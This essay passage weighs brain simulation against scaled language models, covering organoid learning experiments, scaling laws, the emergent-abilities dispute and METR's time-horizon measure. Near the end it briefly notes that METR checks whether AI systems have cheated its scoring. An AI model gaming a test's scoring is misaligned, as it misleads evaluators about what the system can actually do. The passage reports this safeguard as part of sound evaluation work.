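A University of Tokyo experiment suggests that how the tissue is connected matters. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) reports that Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team grew human brain organoids on chips, alone or in connected pairs or threes. Every day for two weeks, the researchers stimulated two places 100 times each and recorded activity elsewhere. They then used a machine-learning program to identify from the recordings which place they had stimulated. At first, the program did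 no better than guessing. After the two weeks, it succeeded only with the groups of three, in which two organoids received the signals and the third was recorded.

Pairs of organoids did no better than single ones despite having twice the tissue, which counts against size as the explanation. But only the groups of three received the two signals in separate organoids. Stimulating two places on the same organoid within a group of three would show whether the separation mattered more than the extra tissue.

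Another 2026 study used human organoids to process touch signals from Braille characters. Combined, the organoids reached up to 83% accuracy (McRae, 2026, *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*). Three organoids together did significantly better than one, but the scientists aren't sure why (*Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing*, 2026).

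The most thorough search for good training conditions came from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a 6-by-6 grid. A sensor gave one value if the smell of food was strongest ahead, another if it was strongest to the left, and a third if it was strongest to the right or behind. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right.

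The team tried 1,296 ways of stimulating the cells. Luck would put about 13 of them in the top 1% of random play, so the team retested a shortlist of 64, four times each, on longer tasks. Twelve settings did consistently better than the baselines and also worked on other cultures. Over five short episodes, the agent's moves came to agree better with the sensor. Agreement did not rise in a dish without neurons or when the researchers scrambled which region controlled which move. They had picked the runs for this comparison by score, which may exaggerate the rise, and agreement fell in the lowest-scoring runs they picked.

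The cultures also scored 18 to 25% higher than a deep-learning program that had the same 150 steps of practice. Such programs usually need far more practice, and a three-line program, with one line for each sensor value, could find the food without practice. Zhou and colleagues left simple rules out of the comparison because they wanted to compare systems that learn. They also avoid calling the effect memory, and say it is unknown whether the method would work with richer senses.

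An organoid can contain several million real neurons, more than ten times as many as a fly's brain. Yet a fly can find food, court and escape danger, while an organoid learns to balance a pole and then loses the skill. Full detail and large numbers of neurons are evidently not enough without a suitable arrangement, although organoid tissue is also immature and lacks the dopamine signals that a living brain uses to learn.

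### The reductionist's reply

A reductionist can accept all of this and still be right that none of the missing parts is an obstacle in principle. Dopamine, growing synapses, muscles and a world to move in are physical things that follow laws, so a builder can add them to the simulation. Physics programs already simulate limbs and contact with the ground well enough for robotics research. The pole-balancing results from the dish also offer some encouragement. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part in the study, concludes from them that cortical tissue has an intrinsic capacity for adaptive computation.

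The original claim was that a detailed enough simulation of neurons would be intelligent, but the reply adds that it also needs a body, a world and a past. This barely weakens the copy claim, because the copy's connections already hold its past. It weakens the generic claim much more. The upbringing would have to supply most of what the brain could do, and if the brain failed, its builders could always say that it needed another year of experience, just as they can always say that a model needs more detail.

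They could avoid that excuse by comparing the simulation with a real animal of the same age. A simulated mouse with two weeks of experience should do what a two-week-old mouse does, and its builders could check this long before the simulated mouse was an adult. These checks would also provide the intermediate measure of progress that Seung found missing from Markram's plans.

The reply also weakens the case for simulating neurons in detail. If a generic brain would get most of its abilities from years of learning, a network of much simpler units might learn as much from the same experience, and would take far less computation to run.

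## Comparing with artificial networks made larger

A large language model is a network of simple rate units, without the spikes, ion channels or dendrites of biological neurons. It learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts millions or billions of parameters to make that token more likely. Engineers have made these networks thousands of times larger, so they are the best available evidence on the scale claim, that any structured computation would be intelligent if it were large enough.

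### What a scaling law predicts

If a network gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token, called the loss, is −ln *p*. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a quarter gives 1.39. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues described how the average loss over a large amount of text falls as networks grow. Such a scaling law often has the form

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

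*C* is the amount of computation used in training, though the size of the network or the amount of text can take its place. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain at any scale, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and researchers fit *a* and *b* to the results of smaller networks. If *b* is 0.05, using ten times as much computation multiplies the avoidable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. Halving the avoidable loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computation, or about a million times. The gains are predictable, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

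The law predicts average loss, which is a poor guide to any particular ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger network raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by less than 0.00005, too little to show on the loss curve that the network has learned arithmetic. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that a network learns separate skills one at a time, the most common first, and that these separate gains add up to a smooth curve.

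### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger networks have it and smaller ones lack it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. This condition is looser than weak or strong emergence because it concerns only whether the trend across network sizes predicts the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A network with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

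Another example Wei and colleagues collected shows how easily people can misread a failure. GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings when it saw only one worked example. OpenAI, which built it, suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed training a different kind of network of about the same size. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design as GPT-3 and 540 billion parameters. Builders of simulated brains likewise tend to blame their failures on missing detail, but in this case a larger network was enough.

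In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the network gets each right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the examiner gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
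| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |

Accuracy on each step rises steadily, but the score barely changes at first and then rises by 24 points in the last row. A pass mark makes the jump even sharper. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score grows smoothly with scale *s*, as *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold *τ*. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when log *s* passes (*τ* − *b*)/*a*, although nothing special happens inside the network at that point.

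*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted published results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

The ability is still real under their argument, since a network that solves a third of ten-step problems is much more useful than one that solves a thousandth. But its timing is no longer mysterious, because someone who tracked accuracy on single steps could have seen the improvement coming. The argument also weakens the excuse that a simulated brain will become intelligent only when its last ingredient is in place, since its builders could look for gradual improvement on a finer measure before then.

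### The replies

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved in small networks even while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that sudden jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the network chooses one answer and there are no success rates for separate steps to multiply.

Several later papers looked for jumps that still appear under a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested networks on multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. It recorded the probability each network gave to the correct option and whether the network chose it. Both measures began to improve only after the network's average loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain point. If that holds generally, an ability depends on how well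 a network has learned to predict text, and making the network larger is one of several ways to improve its predictions.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined networks trained on addition from different random starting points. It scored each network on a continuous scale, using its largest loss on any single token of the answer. The scores still fell into separate clusters, so some networks seem to have found a method that others missed. A network's size may affect its odds of finding the method. If so, an average over many networks would change smoothly with size even if each network either has the ability or lacks it.

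Abrupt changes also happen while a single network trains. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 networks by Olsson and colleagues. All those with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before the change, having the earlier part of a text reduced their loss by less than 0.15. Afterwards it reduced their loss by about 0.4, whatever their size, which is like multiplying the probability of the right token by 1.5. Each network stayed the same size throughout, so the change came from more training rather than more units.

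Others think the abilities are real but not new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and skill at using examples in the prompt. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) notes, citing Snell and colleagues, that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can bring out abilities that smaller networks have but don't show.

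Some famous jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored, but networks do sometimes change abruptly. This dispute has limited bearing on the scale claim, because both sides accept that larger networks can do more, and an ability that arrived gradually would support the claim just as well.

### What would count as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides in the dispute are looking at the wrong thing. Like Rizi, they call a property emergent only if one can predict the system's behaviour without most of its details. They add that the system must have reorganised to make this possible. The change can be gradual, and a sudden jump is not enough. For example, a half-written program does nothing until someone adds the last loop, but nobody calls the finished program emergent.

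On this view, researchers have to look inside the network. In the best-known case, they trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity encoded where the pieces were. This looks like the kind of compact model that Krakauer and colleagues want. However, they cite another study that found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the encoded board to choose moves.

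Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of order. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, and their collective behaviour comes from their interactions alone. The researchers call this "knowledge-out" emergence. In a language model, training adjusts every connection individually to fit an enormous body of human writing, so the structure comes from outside. They call this "knowledge-in" and put brains, which evolution and experience have shaped, in the same class.

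The waves in Blue Brain's model of rat cortex were knowledge-out in this sense, because they appeared as soon as the cells began to interact. Markram hoped intelligence would appear the same way. But if intelligence is knowledge-in, a builder has to copy the knowledge from a brain that already has it or give the simulation enough experience to acquire it.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

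METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the most widely followed measures of what AI can do. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a curve for each AI system that relates the system's chance of success to this time. A standard curve of this type is

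P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *k* sets how steeply success declines, and *h* is the system's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, and the system usually finishes several times faster than a person.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure on 20 November with tasks that take people far longer (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

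The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But if the human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one 40-hour working week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not make tasks harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

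The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do any eight-hour job. In November it added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest systems were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas systems a year earlier had been clearly below it.

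Results on ordinary work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six systems on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The six included the two highest-scoring systems on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks. Faisal reports a larger gap. The investor Ramez Naam used company data to estimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolating METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

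These limits are serious, but a system that often completes a day's skilled programming and answers questions on law, medicine and history is competent over a very wide range, far wider than any existing simulation of neurons.

### What this means for simulating neurons

Biological detail is not necessary for much of what people call intelligence. Large artificial networks have none of the features that separate a compartmental neuron from a rate unit, and they have fewer connections than a human brain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about one for every 570 synapses in the CerebroSim model of the human brain. Machines that talk back and search the internet by themselves, as Markram wanted in 2009, now exist, and their makers built them without simulating biological neurons.

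This weakens the argument that builders must simulate neurons closely because nothing simpler could think. It does not show that a detailed simulation would fail, since there may be many ways to produce intelligence, or that a coarse model could copy a particular brain. Someone who wants to reproduce one mouse, with its memories and habits, still has to find out which details of that mouse matter.

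These networks are also evidence against the scale claim as its defenders usually state it. Before training, a network has its full size and structure, but its parameters are random. If it has 50,000 possible tokens, it gives each a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000 and writes gibberish. Training changes only the values of the parameters, and the same network can then write programs. CerebroSim resembles a network before training, because its 100 trillion synapses are random and never change.

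Comparisons between trained networks also suggest that performance depends on more than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which networks of 137 and 175 billion parameters did no better than chance but a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM succeeded, perhaps because it had better training data. They also describe a network of 1.3 billion parameters that people preferred to much larger ones after it had trained on human feedback. Engineers usually increase size, training text and computation together, so the trend toward better performance can't show the effect of size alone.

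A weaker version of the scale claim still holds. A flexible network becomes broadly competent if it is large enough and trains on enough of the right data. Training matters at least as much as size, because it selects the few useful computations from all those a network of that size could perform.

### Those who deny that this is intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models have impressive capabilities, and expect many of these to exceed human ones, but they deny that this amounts to intelligence. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, but unlike a gifted mathematician, who is often bad at sums, it can't see that two of its functions are alike or adapt one of them to a new purpose. They see intelligence as solving many problems with a few compact ideas and little energy, or doing "more with less". Language models instead do more by using more parameters,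 text and power.

Krakauer and colleagues also say that people can reorganise their thinking from a sentence of instruction. In one experiment, monkeys and humans learned a set of associations by trial and error, and a similar pattern of activity formed in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. A spoken explanation could produce that pattern in a human within minutes. They say nobody has shown anything like this in a language model.

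Their point about efficiency is strong. A person who heard 30,000 words a day would need more than 150 years to hear the 2.5 billion tokens that the networks in Olsson's study processed before they learned to use context well. But by the definition used here, an inefficient system can still be intelligent. Language models routinely attempt tasks they have never met from a written description, which no calculator can do, so the comparison with a calculator is weaker than it looks. Their behaviour alone can't settle whether they do this with compact ideas or a great many special cases, because that depends on how they work inside.

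Learning is a better reason for doubt. A language model in use can learn from examples in its prompt, but its parameters normally stay fixed, so it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless someone stores notes for it or trains it again.

Searle's objection applies to language models as well as simulated brains. If it is correct, neither kind of system understands anything, but that is no reason to expect either to perform badly.

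### The seven tests

| Test | Large language models, late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Criterion written first | Yes for METR's checkable tasks, which a program scores. No for the early lists of sudden abilities, which researchers compiled after seeing the results |
| 2. Fitted parameters declared and kept apart from the claim | Training fits every parameter, so only tasks outside the training data count |
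| 3. Rewired control fails | No brain wiring to test, but the same network with random parameters fails |
| 4. Predicts interventions and new situations | Copes with many new tasks, but is not a model of any brain, so there are no responses to predict |
| 5. Body cannot do the work alone | Passes, because the software that gives the network its tools can't do the tasks without it |
| 6. Generalises and learns | Generalises widely, does less well where success is hard to check, and learns mostly within a conversation |
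| 7. More detail or scale raises the score | Yes for scale, though data and training methods improved too |

The second test is the hardest to apply. Companies rarely publish their training data, so an outsider often can't tell a general ability from the memory of a similar example, as Krakauer and colleagues point out. METR keeps its test tasks private and checks whether systems have cheated the scoring. Those precautions don't rule out every shortcut, but memory alone seems unlikely to get a system through a day's work of debugging in which each repair reveals a new fault.

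Builders of artificial networks can plot ability against computation over many orders of magnitude, but simulated brains lack comparable evidence. To get it, someone would have to train point-neuron and compartmental versions of one network on the same experience, give both the same amount of computation, and plot their scores on the same tasks as the networks grew. If detail matters for intelligence, the compartmental version's curve should rise above the other's. If it stays below, the extra computation would have been more useful in a larger network of simpler units.
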